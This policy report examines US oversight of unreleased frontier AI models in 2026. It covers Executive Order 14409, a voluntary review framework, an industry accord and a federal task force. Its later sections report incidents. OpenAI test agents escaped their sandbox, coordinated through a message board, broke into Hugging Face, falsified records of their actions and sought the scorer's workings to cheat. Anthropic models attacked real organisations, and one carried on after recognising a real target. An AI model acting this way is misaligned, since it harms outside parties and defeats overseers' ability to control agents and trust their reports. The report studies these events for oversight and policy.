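# Government oversight of AI models that have not been released: the proposals in Congress and the arguments about them

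## What is an undisclosed model, and why does every leading AI company have one?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability that any developer has reached. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build these models, and their staff use each new one for weeks or months before the public can. A model is undisclosed as long as only the company's staff know that it exists and can use it. The term comes from *Under the Radar* (2026), by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former officials of the first Trump administration. *Under the Radar* argues that the US government should learn of such models much earlier.

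Federal policy has so far applied mainly to the release of models. In June 2026 President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, under which companies may volunteer their most capable models for government testing before they share them with outside partners. The order largely doesn't cover models that a company keeps for its own use. In August Senator Jim Banks asked the Treasury Secretary how to close this gap, which the institute had called the "undisclosed-models loophole". Bills in Congress and laws in California, New York and the European Union relate to the same problem.

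### One model, from training to release

Anthropic documented the early history of one model, Claude Mythos Preview, in some detail. It published a system card, the technical report that usually accompanies a new model, even though it had decided not to offer Mythos Preview to the general public.

First, in pretraining, a model learns patterns from an enormous amount of data. For Mythos Preview, this data came from the web, public and private datasets, and other AI models. In post-training, engineers train the model further until it behaves as an assistant and refuses certain requests. Along the way they save copies, called snapshots. They also keep a "helpful-only" version, which lets testers see what the model can do without safeguards. At this point only the people who train and test the model can run it, and few others have reason to know it exists.

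Employees across an AI company can start using a model before it is finished and before the public knows it exists. When early signs in training suggested that Mythos Preview would be very capable, Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review (a check on whether a model acts as its makers intend) before opening an early version to staff at large. The company had never done this before, and did so because it worried that the model might damage its systems. Staff use began on 24 February 2026. OpenAI has since described a similar check for its model GPT-6 Astra, a "blocking alignment evaluation process" that comes before internal use.

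Staff already use the model while safety tuning and testing continue. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to outside groups, including government organisations, to test for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Under a strict reading of the institute's definition, a model is no longer undisclosed once an outside tester has a copy or a login. Even then, the public doesn't know about the model, and the company has chosen who does.

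A data leak exposed Mythos Preview nine days before Anthropic confirmed its existence on 7 April, according to a personal blog, alexcloudstar (2026), in *Claude Mythos*. When it announced the model, Anthropic gave access only to trusted partners, which are outside organisations selected to receive a model before general release, often to find and repair security flaws. These partners maintain important software, and Anthropic's terms restricted them to cybersecurity work. Anthropic limited access because the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own, so broad access might have helped attackers as well as defenders.

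Anthropic never made Mythos Preview generally available. In June 2026 it released a successor in two forms. Fable 5 went to the public with extra safeguards that block work in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted partners without the relevant safeguards. The two are otherwise identical, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. A "public release" may therefore include only a restricted version of a model, while only a few partners can use its full abilities.

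### Unreleased, undisclosed and internally deployed

An unreleased model is one that the public cannot use, whether or not the company has announced it. Every undisclosed model is unreleased, but many unreleased models are publicly known. Mythos Preview stopped being undisclosed no later than the leak, but it remained unreleased. People outside OpenAI also knew about two of its unreleased models. *The Hidden AI Frontier*, by Acharya and Delaney, describes one that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 and that the company did not plan to release for months. OpenAI later withdrew the other, GPT-6.1 Astra, before its release because of what the commentator Zvi, in *AI #188*, described as alignment failures.

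OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months, according to *How useful is the information you get*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research. o1 was an early "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before it answers.

Officials can ask a company about a model it has announced, and can ask to test it, but nobody outside the company knows to ask about an undisclosed model unless an employee or the company reveals that it exists.

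Internal deployment is a company's use of a model for its own work, such as writing code or running research. Researchers disagree about whether the term covers models that have also been released. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, confined it to AI systems available exclusively to the organisation that develops them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) rejects that limit, because a company may also give a model it sells to the public privileged internal tasks, such as generating training data, evaluating other models or maintaining development infrastructure. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, likewise count released models that run inside the company with wider access or weaker safety filters. The broader definition is more useful to lawmakers,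 because a rule confined to unreleased models would miss a public model that runs the company's research with its safeguards off.

### Why companies wait

Any company that trains its own models will have an undisclosed one for at least a short time, since the model exists before the company tells anyone about it. The America First Policy Institute calls undisclosed models universal in the industry and attributes the delay mostly to ordinary engineering. Staff need weeks to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, to build the infrastructure that makes it cheaper to run, and to improve its performance on the tasks customers care about.

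A company may also decide never to release a very large model because it is too expensive to run for millions of users. The company can instead use it to train a smaller model, a technique called distillation, and sell that one. Rivals can do the same if they collect enough of the large model's answers, which is another reason not to sell access to it. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected companies to keep their large base models and offer only the cheaper models distilled from them.

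Meanwhile, the company's staff use the model a lot. The America First Policy Institute, citing Anthropic's figures, notes that the company's employees produced eight times as much code per person in the second quarter of 2026 as they had on average before 2025, and that AI wrote more than 80% of it. If a model speeds up work on its successor, a company has a motive to keep it from competitors. Stix and colleagues argued that companies might therefore offer outsiders less. Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear view in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected public deployment.

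The sample is small, and the interviewees were describing what they expect to happen. They also saw pressures against secrecy, because companies need revenue, insiders leak, and the industry likes to boast about what its models can do. Engineering work and safety concerns adequately explain the documented delays. It remains plausible that companies will keep models secret for the sake of a research lead, and outsiders would have trouble detecting this if it had already begun.

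### How long the wait lasts

Published figures run from a few weeks to ten months, but they do not all measure the same thing.

| Model | What the figure measures | Length | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Internal use and safety work before launch | about 6 months | Delaney and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | End of pretraining to release | about 7 months | Redwood Research |
| o1 | Period of secrecy | 10 months | Redwood Research |
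| o3 | Announcement to release | about 4 months | America First Policy Institute |
| GPT-5 | Outside testers' access before launch | 3 weeks | Delaney and colleagues |
| Claude Mythos Preview | First wide staff use to announcement | 6 weeks | Delaney and colleagues |

The institute's own example, the reasoning model o3, shows the difficulty. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it about four months later. The model was unreleased during those months but already public knowledge, and the four-month figure excludes any time OpenAI's staff had access to it before the announcement.

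Delaney and colleagues believe that the internal-only period has become shorter since GPT-4, citing three weeks for GPT-5. They acknowledge in a footnote that this is how long METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access before launch. OpenAI may have used the model internally for much longer. Redwood Research also holds that companies now release models fairly soon after they finish training and evaluation, which it attributes to competition, but it bases this on general observation rather than a count. The six-week figure for Mythos Preview is better supported because Anthropic published both dates. However, it measures the time until a few partners got access, and there is no date for the model's general release.

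The America First Policy Institute offers the only recent industry-wide estimate. It wrote in early 2026 that undisclosed models at the top companies were about two months ahead of the public frontier. This lead is the time public models would need to catch up in capability, which may differ from how long a company holds a model back. The institute states the figure in one sentence and does not explain how it was calculated, so it is best read as an informed guess. No systematic measurement across companies appears to exist. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis since updated, adds Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to the models that staff appear to have used before the public did. This supports the pattern but does not show how long the lead is.

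Shorter waits would not necessarily narrow the gap between what a company's staff can use and what the public can use. If progress becomes twice as fast, a six-week delay withholds twice as much of it from the public. The institute thinks the gap is probably widening because programmes for trusted partners have added a stage between staff access and public release. Both arguments are reasonable, but no data is given for either.

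### A company that has released nothing

For some models the wait may never end. A company can use a model internally for the whole of its working life, as *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* points out, and at least one well-funded developer has yet to release anything. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. The company describes itself as having "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", meaning an AI system that surpasses human intellectual abilities and remains under control. It has raised about $8 billion, $5 billion of it from the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*

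In late August 2026, Globes reported a claim by Gavin Baker, an investor in SSI, that the company's first model would appear within days (*SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*). As of 14 November, SSI had released no model, product or research paper, according to the forecasting firm FutureSearch (2026), which estimated a 5% chance of any release or public demonstration before the end of the year.

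Safe Superintelligence may have a model that rivals those of the largest companies, or it may have only experiments; outsiders don't know. The America First Policy Institute asserts that the US government has no visibility into the company because it has never released a model. The evidence doesn't establish this, since officials could have been briefed privately. But if a review begins only when a company plans a release, Safe Superintelligence has no occasion to disclose its work until then. Other young laboratories are in the same position. Citing *The Economist*, Singh reports that investors put $23 billion into 29 new AI research companies over two years, and that fewer than 35% of these had a commercial product. Most are probably far from the frontier, but outsiders have little way to tell without a release.

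### What orders, statutes and letters can compel

The proposals for closing this gap differ in legal weight. An executive order directs federal agencies, and it can bind a private company only where the Constitution or an existing statute gives the president that power. A bill has no legal force until Congress passes it and it becomes a statute, normally with the president's signature. A statute can impose duties on companies directly and penalize those that don't comply. A think tank's policy option is advice. The recipient of a senator's letter may decline to answer it, although a congressional committee can back its own requests with a subpoena.

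On 2 June 2026, the president issued Executive Order 14409, which let companies decide whether to take part. By contrast, on 12 June the Commerce Department used its statutory export-control powers to bar Anthropic from giving foreign persons access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic responded by cutting off all users until the department relaxed the restrictions.

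## What does Executive Order 14409 cover, and where does it stop?

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), mostly concerns cyber defence. Agencies must protect federal computer systems against AI-assisted attacks, the Treasury must form a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and distributes repairs, and the Attorney General must prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Only one of the order's five sections, section 3 ("Secure Frontier Model Deployment"), deals with the review of new models.

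### The model-review section, clause by clause

Section 3 gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to design a classified test of AI models and a voluntary framework for the companies that build them. Three departments lead the work: the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through CISA, the civilian cyber-defence agency). They must consult the White House and the Commerce Department, which houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI already tests AI models. In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), line-by-line comments by researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published the day after the signing, Daniel Remler called it a mystery that CAISI was not at least a joint lead.

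Clause (a) requires officials to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes this determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others. The order contains no threshold and, as the Congressional Research Service pointed out in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), no definition of "covered frontier model". It is also unclear whether the NSA director only sets the threshold or also rules on each model. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) understood the director to make the final decision. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS observed that the order provides no way to resolve a disagreement between a company and the government about a model.

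His colleague James Sanders found the secrecy unusual, because evaluators often keep test questions private but routinely publish their methods and results. A fixed threshold would cover a growing share of models as more developers reach it, while a rising threshold would cover only the most advanced. A classified process gives officials more discretion, and outsiders have to trust them to use it well. Sanders also noted that the test covers only cyber risks. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon, or do much of a company's research, falls outside the order if its hacking ability is below the threshold.

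Clause (b) describes the voluntary framework. Under it, developers would be able to:

- ask the government to determine whether "model(s) under development" are covered frontier models;
- give the government access to covered frontier models for up to 30 days before they plan to release them "to other trusted partners", with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property;
- work with the government to choose the trusted partners that will have early access.

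Thirty days is a maximum, so a company could offer two days, or none, without breaching the order. The order also doesn't specify the form of access, such as whether officials may test a version of the model without its safeguards.

The 30 days end when the model goes to partners, which may be much earlier than the public launch that news reports often mention. The access clause can therefore cover an unreleased model, but only if the company plans to share it with someone outside. Claude Mythos Preview would have been covered if the order had existed at the time, because Anthropic planned to share it with partners. The order does not define "release" or "trusted partners", so it is unclear whether lending a model to an outside tester counts.

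Clause (c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. This limits what officials can do under section 3, but section 5 expressly preserves their powers under other laws. Clause (c) doesn't mention a duty simply to notify the government that a model exists, but the order creates no such duty, since everything in clause (b) is voluntary for developers.

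### Does the order reach a model that stays inside the company?

The section times the government's access to a model relative to its planned release, which suggests that a model used only by a company's own staff is not covered. But the section also lets companies ask about models that are still "under development", which suggests that such a model could be covered.

The wording on access suggests that the order does not cover models a company has no plan to share. The 30 days count back from the date when developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". Without such a plan there is no date, so the access period never starts. The section's heading refers to "deployment", which fits this reading, although deployment can also mean internal use. In his comments for CNAS, Sanders likewise wrote that the access clause applies only to models that a company plans to release externally.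 He added that it could push companies to keep more of their models for internal use.

No published account of the reviews describes a company holding a model back for this reason, and up to 30 days of voluntary testing is a small burden compared with the revenue from a successful product. Companies would have a stronger incentive to hold models back if they expected a review to end in restrictions on the release.

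The wording on assessment is broader because it includes models "under development", which may be months from release or may never be released. The definition of a covered frontier model depends on what the model can do in a cyber test, regardless of whether anyone outside the company will use it. The order also sets no time limit on when a developer may ask for a determination. A company could therefore ask the government whether a model that only its employees use meets the threshold. Someone would have to run the classified test to find out, so officials would learn that the model exists, and something about its cyber capabilities, well before any release.

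Even so, officials would learn little else. If the NSA found that the model met the threshold, the company would have no further obligations under the order until it planned to share the model. It would not have to tell officials what its staff were using the model for, or let them test it again after more training. On balance, the text allows a company to submit an in-house model for assessment but provides for a period of government access only when a release is planned. If the company chooses not to submit the model, the choice between the two readings makes no practical difference, because the order does not let officials start the process themselves.

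The Congressional Research Service said a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. It did not mention models that companies keep for themselves. It also said that companies taking part may face more probing questions about how they built and tested their models, which gives a cautious company some reason to put off talking to the government until it has to.

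On 5 June Trump issued a related document, National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, which directs defence and intelligence agencies to work with industry so that national security staff can use the most advanced frontier models. It also directs agencies to help companies secure their data centres. As the Congressional Research Service describes it, the memorandum concerns the government's own use of AI and the protection of AI technology, and it doesn't ask companies to report their internal models.

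### The draft that Trump did not sign in May

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, saying he didn't want the government to slow innovation. According to BGR, his former AI adviser David Sacks had reportedly raised concerns. The draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access before a developer shared a covered model with partners. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days.

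The change to 30 days was the main difference between the two versions. The one other difference BGR noted was that the signed order names the Secretary of Commerce, while the draft went directly to the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency within the Commerce Department. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President Vance, considered the shorter period a minor win for the industry and the rest of the order largely unchanged. The post *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, on the forum LessWrong, also welcomed the change, arguing that 90 days is longer than a whole product cycle.

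The shorter period matters more for internal use than this debate suggests. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its wider staff on 24 February and to its partners on 7 April. Under the signed order's terms, the government could have gained access on 8 March at the earliest, 12 days after wide staff use began. Under the May draft, it could have gained access on 7 January, almost seven weeks before wide staff use. There might have been no finished model to test in January, and Anthropic could have offered a shorter period under either version. But the draft's 90 days would at least have allowed for a review before the company began using the model widely.

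Neither version would have given the government a period of access to a model that the company never intended to share. Nothing in BGR's comparison suggests that officials removed a provision on internal use from the May draft.

### A framework that the public cannot read

On 3 August an official announced that the administration had completed the voluntary framework, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Gioino (2026) reported in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* that the administration did not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. She cited Politico's report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft in late July and submitted edits. A White House official told Politico that the administration was also talking to "many more" companies.

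On 4 August officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller AI companies were unhappy that the rules remained private. A coalition of groups from the left and the right later asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the preview had largely left out open-source developers. The complaint has some merit, because only companies that have read the framework can plan their releases around it.

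The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers among the things outsiders did not know. The framework may well state whether "under development" includes models that a company keeps for itself, but until the administration publishes it, only officials and the companies that have read it can tell.

Sources cited in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) said that the Commerce Department manages the reviews, which had already covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. This gives the department a larger role than the text of the order suggests and may answer Remler's objection, though the NSA may still set the threshold. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in early September that the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra, and called the process "productive". Neither the government nor a company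 has to publish the results of a review or even reveal that one took place, as CBS News noted in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. None of these accounts mentions a review of a model that its developer meant to keep in-house.

Arrangements before the order also centred on release. Under agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, NIST received major new models before and after they became public, according to the Congressional Research Service. The agreements did not cover every frontier company or provide for publishing the test results.

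### How voluntary the reviews are

Some critics argue that companies cannot really refuse. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026), also by Conner, cites the June export controls on two Anthropic models. Two weeks after the Commerce Department imposed them, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. In July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. Conner concludes that a scheme is voluntary only in name if the government punishes companies that don't comply. The LessWrong post had predicted something similar when Trump signed the order. Caleb Withers of CNAS expected companies to keep in mind that the government already had a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models.

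The export controls do not legally contradict the order, because clause (c) restricts only what section 3 authorises and the Commerce Department relied on separate powers. The article is therefore wrong in law to call them a stark contradiction, but its practical point is better founded. OpenAI changed its launch plans after a request that it was formally free to decline, and other companies will have noticed.

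This pressure works because officials can delay a company's launch. The government has no comparable leverage over a model it doesn't know about. Even if the reviews amount to licensing, they apply only to releases, so a company that keeps a model for its own research still doesn't need permission.

### The senators' letters

The day before the White House meeting, Democratic Senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly wrote to the Secretaries of State, the Treasury and Commerce and to three White House officials (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They asked nine questions and requested a public answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

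The senators asked what standards the administration uses to decide that a model is a national security risk, which agencies decide, and what legal powers they rely on. They also asked whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking and how a company could challenge a decision. They worried most about unpredictability, arguing that customers will turn to Chinese models if the government can restrict an American model without notice. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Gioino that the lower price of Chinese models and the freedom to adapt them mattered more, although he agreed that the administration's unpredictability made things worse.

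None of the senators' nine questions is about a company's internal use of its models. This omission is slightly surprising, because their letter opens with an incident in which OpenAI models escaped from a test environment during an internal evaluation. The senators did ask when the government would restrict "development", which could include work on an unreleased model, but they didn't ask what the government would be entitled to know. They also wrote that a rigorous and predictable process ultimately needs a statute, and offered to work with the administration on one.

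In the second letter, from early October, two Democratic senators asked administration officials what part the industry had played in writing the framework, according to Gold (2026), in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*. The question is fair, since three of the companies under review had edited a draft. It also bears on internal models, because the companies had an obvious interest in how much of their own work the framework covered. There is no public evidence that they asked for a narrower scope.

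### The accord of 29 September

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for advanced AI). Under the accord, each company agrees to four layers of control: monitoring its own models, having an internal team check that the monitoring works, bringing in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and appointing an independent board committee to receive the reports.

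The accord goes further than the order on unreleased models. Companies commit to monitoring what their models can do, and whether they behave as intended, "during training and deployment", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A model in training has not been released, so the commitment applies before launch. Companies also commit to ensuring that their models don't hack into other systems, whether or not a customer is using the model. The accord does not explicitly mention internal use, but exempting it would be hard to reconcile with the wording.

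The findings, however, go to the company's board. The accord does not provide for reports to the government, a government-appointed auditor or a common method of testing, as Kumari pointed out in *US AI accord*. Officials could therefore remain unaware of a model that the auditors had examined thoroughly. According to Curi, Scott Kupor, who directs the federal personnel office and helps lead the administration's AI task force, and other officials believe that outside audits and reports to boards have legal consequences under securities law serious enough to rival traditional government oversight. But securities law mainly protects investors, who may care little about a risk to the public.

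The accord is also voluntary. Asked whether it was binding, Trump said "I think it's morally binding", and Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster", according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson, who attended the meeting, prefers voluntary commitments. The accord states that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Safe Superintelligence, which has released nothing, has not signed it.

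### The task force under Jay Clayton

Five days later Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a task force he called the "Super Intelligence Force". Its members include Kupor, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, according to AP's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Trump's announcement gave no indication of its powers, and nothing published by then gave it a role in enforcing the accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*.

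The task force has 120 days to assess the risks of AI, examine existing laws and recommend a response. Its charter calls for addressing threats without overregulation, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Clayton has rejected a pause in development and argues that consumer-protection and product-liability laws can already deal with harms from AI. Those laws generally apply to products that a company has sold or offered, so they are poorly suited to a model that the company never releases.

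The group's members disagree about how much oversight there should be. Curi reported that Bessent and Wiles had worked behind the scenes for some oversight, including the voluntary reviews, while Michael was wary of rules that might slow development. Kupor warned against fixed rules based on today's knowledge. He said the group might recommend dividing AI regulation among several federal agencies, but that it was too early to know.

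The group held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter. Adopting the charter started the 120 days, which end on about 12 February 2027. At the same meeting, the group commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. The council will examine cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The last topic could easily include models that companies use only internally, but the announcement did not mention them.

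On 3 December members of the task force met the companies that had signed the accord and agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor. It is also to announce a plan and timetable for its technical controls, including those for cyber and biological risks, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Gigantes de IA definem prazos para implementar acordo de segurança* (2026). By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards and will "aim to" have a board committee review compliance. They will coordinate the work through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. None of the published commitments requires a company to tell the government which models its staff are using.

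## What did unreleased models do in 2026 that drew legislators' attention?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task on its own with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had never announced and did not plan to release. Nine days after OpenAI disclosed its role, Anthropic said that three of its own models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests.

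Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reported that the incidents had sped up the debate in Washington about people losing control of AI. Senator Banks used them to argue for earlier disclosure, and a bill on shutting down AI systems reached Congress days after the break-in.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent has to exploit a software weakness to retrieve a hidden string of characters, or flag. OpenAI reduced the models' safeguards for the test because a model that refuses to hack will score badly however skilled it is. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access.

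Instead, the agents found ways to exchange messages and get online. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for several internal systems, according to OpenAI's August technical report. The company says its customers' data was unaffected.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a first note for other agents |
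| Late May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and an OpenAI team notices |
| 27 June | A security alert leads to the hacking test, but staff leave it running |
| 5 July | After a second alert, OpenAI takes a compromised internal system offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects it to its own agents |
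| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and had cut the agents off by 13 July. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. It did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI found out because other agents attacking its internal network set off an alert on 19 July.

### The prototype behind most of the attack

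In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) attributed the break-in to GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later it clarified that the second model was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release. The access period in Executive Order 14409 would therefore never have started for the prototype. OpenAI could at most have volunteered it for assessment, and in July officials had not yet finished the framework for that.

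Only a small number of OpenAI's staff used the prototype, so it closely fits the America First Policy Institute's idea of an undisclosed model. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been in staged release since late June, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, according to a Redwood Research researcher who helped investigate the incident (Greenblatt, 2026). On 19 July, agents running on another internal model, from the same family as GPT-6 Astra, gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's computing clusters. OpenAI did not plan to release that model either.

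The agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, not while doing everyday work for OpenAI, so a law that covered only internal deployment might miss the best-known incident of the year. The first warning signs appeared even earlier, while OpenAI was training its models.

### Warnings before the break-in

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that one of the company's teams noticed the agents' messages and some forbidden internet access in late May, weeks before the breach. After the alert of 27 June, responders traced the activity to the hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal system, and responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They repaired the faults they knew about and restarted the tests two days later. The leaders of that response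 did not understand the significance of the agents' messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

OpenAI already had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning and flag signs of misconduct. They covered most of its internal coding agents and many training runs, but not these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, because the company knew what the agents had done when it refined its monitoring. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever it trains or tests a tool-using model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false.

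OpenAI also had trouble finding every copy of the models involved. It reported that by 23 July it had shut down all work with the prototype's model family, but it then found another version in use and shut that down on 29 July. If a company needs several days to account for its own models during an emergency, a regulator can't assume that a routine list of them will be complete.

### What the outside reviewers found

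OpenAI invited three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board. These agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

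OpenAI had first explained the break-in as an attempt to steal test solutions. The reviewers found that the agents were mainly looking for information about how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many had impossible tasks, because the weakness they were supposed to exploit could not be exploited. These agents had already worked out the answers, called flags, by other means, but their reasoning showed that they expected the scorer to reject an answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI had never implemented that check, so the break-in could not have improved their scores. By OpenAI's count, 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved.

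Agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, then joined in anyway to help the others. Some refused. The reviewers also found that agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts. These were small trials, and the falsifications were meant to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. But the reviewers could not rule out larger falsifications that they had missed. This is a serious problem for oversight because an inspector would rely on the same records.

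OpenAI set the period for the review, the parties agreed on seven questions, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. The review did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, or how well OpenAI responded. The reviewers had six days on site and could not run the prototype themselves. They had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, and were not confident that they would have noticed if it had lied. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 of free use of its models for the analysis.

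Wijk and colleagues worried that their report might discourage other companies from volunteering for outside review. They admit that this concern influenced some editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. Their evidence of what the agents did is strong because it rests on about 1,300 transcripts and the message board itself, but the explanation of how training produced the behaviour comes from OpenAI alone.

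Cotra later wrote that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", as Mother Jones reported. The review supports a narrower conclusion, that hundreds of agents cooperated against their instructions and harmed another company in pursuit of a test score. The investigation did not examine whether they would have gone further.

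### Anthropic's three break-ins

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs in which its models might have reached the internet. It found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Three organisations were affected.

Irregular, an outside testing company, had supplied the test environments. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. The models, instructed to break into a fictional target, attacked real systems that they took to be part of the exercise.

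- **Opus 4.7**, a released model, attacked the same company in four runs. It extracted credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In every run it eventually recognised that the system was real, and it carried on.
- **Mythos 5** published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to go further. Early in the run its reasoning noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, but it concluded that the internet it saw was simulated.
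- **An internal research test model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Two of the three models, the research model and Mythos 5, have never been available to the public. Mythos 5 went only to trusted partners, who received it in June. Anthropic traced the earliest incidents to April but did not date each run, so the Opus 4.7 runs may have taken place before that model's release, and the Mythos 5 run may have taken place before partners had access.

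The three models' behaviour does not suggest that unreleased models are more dangerous than released ones. Opus 4.7, the released model, was the only one to continue after recognising a real target, while the newest and least public model stopped. Anthropic sees this as a hopeful sign but warns that three incidents in different tests are not a controlled comparison. It also attributes the incidents more to faulty test setups than to the models' aims. That fairly describes how the incidents began, but it does less to excuse Opus 4.7 for continuing.

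### An Australian Medicare portal

In June, an AI model also gained access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's government health programme, but the government did not receive a report until September. It is unconfirmed whether the model had been released, so the case is better evidence of slow reporting than of a gap in the rules for unreleased models.

### How long outsiders waited

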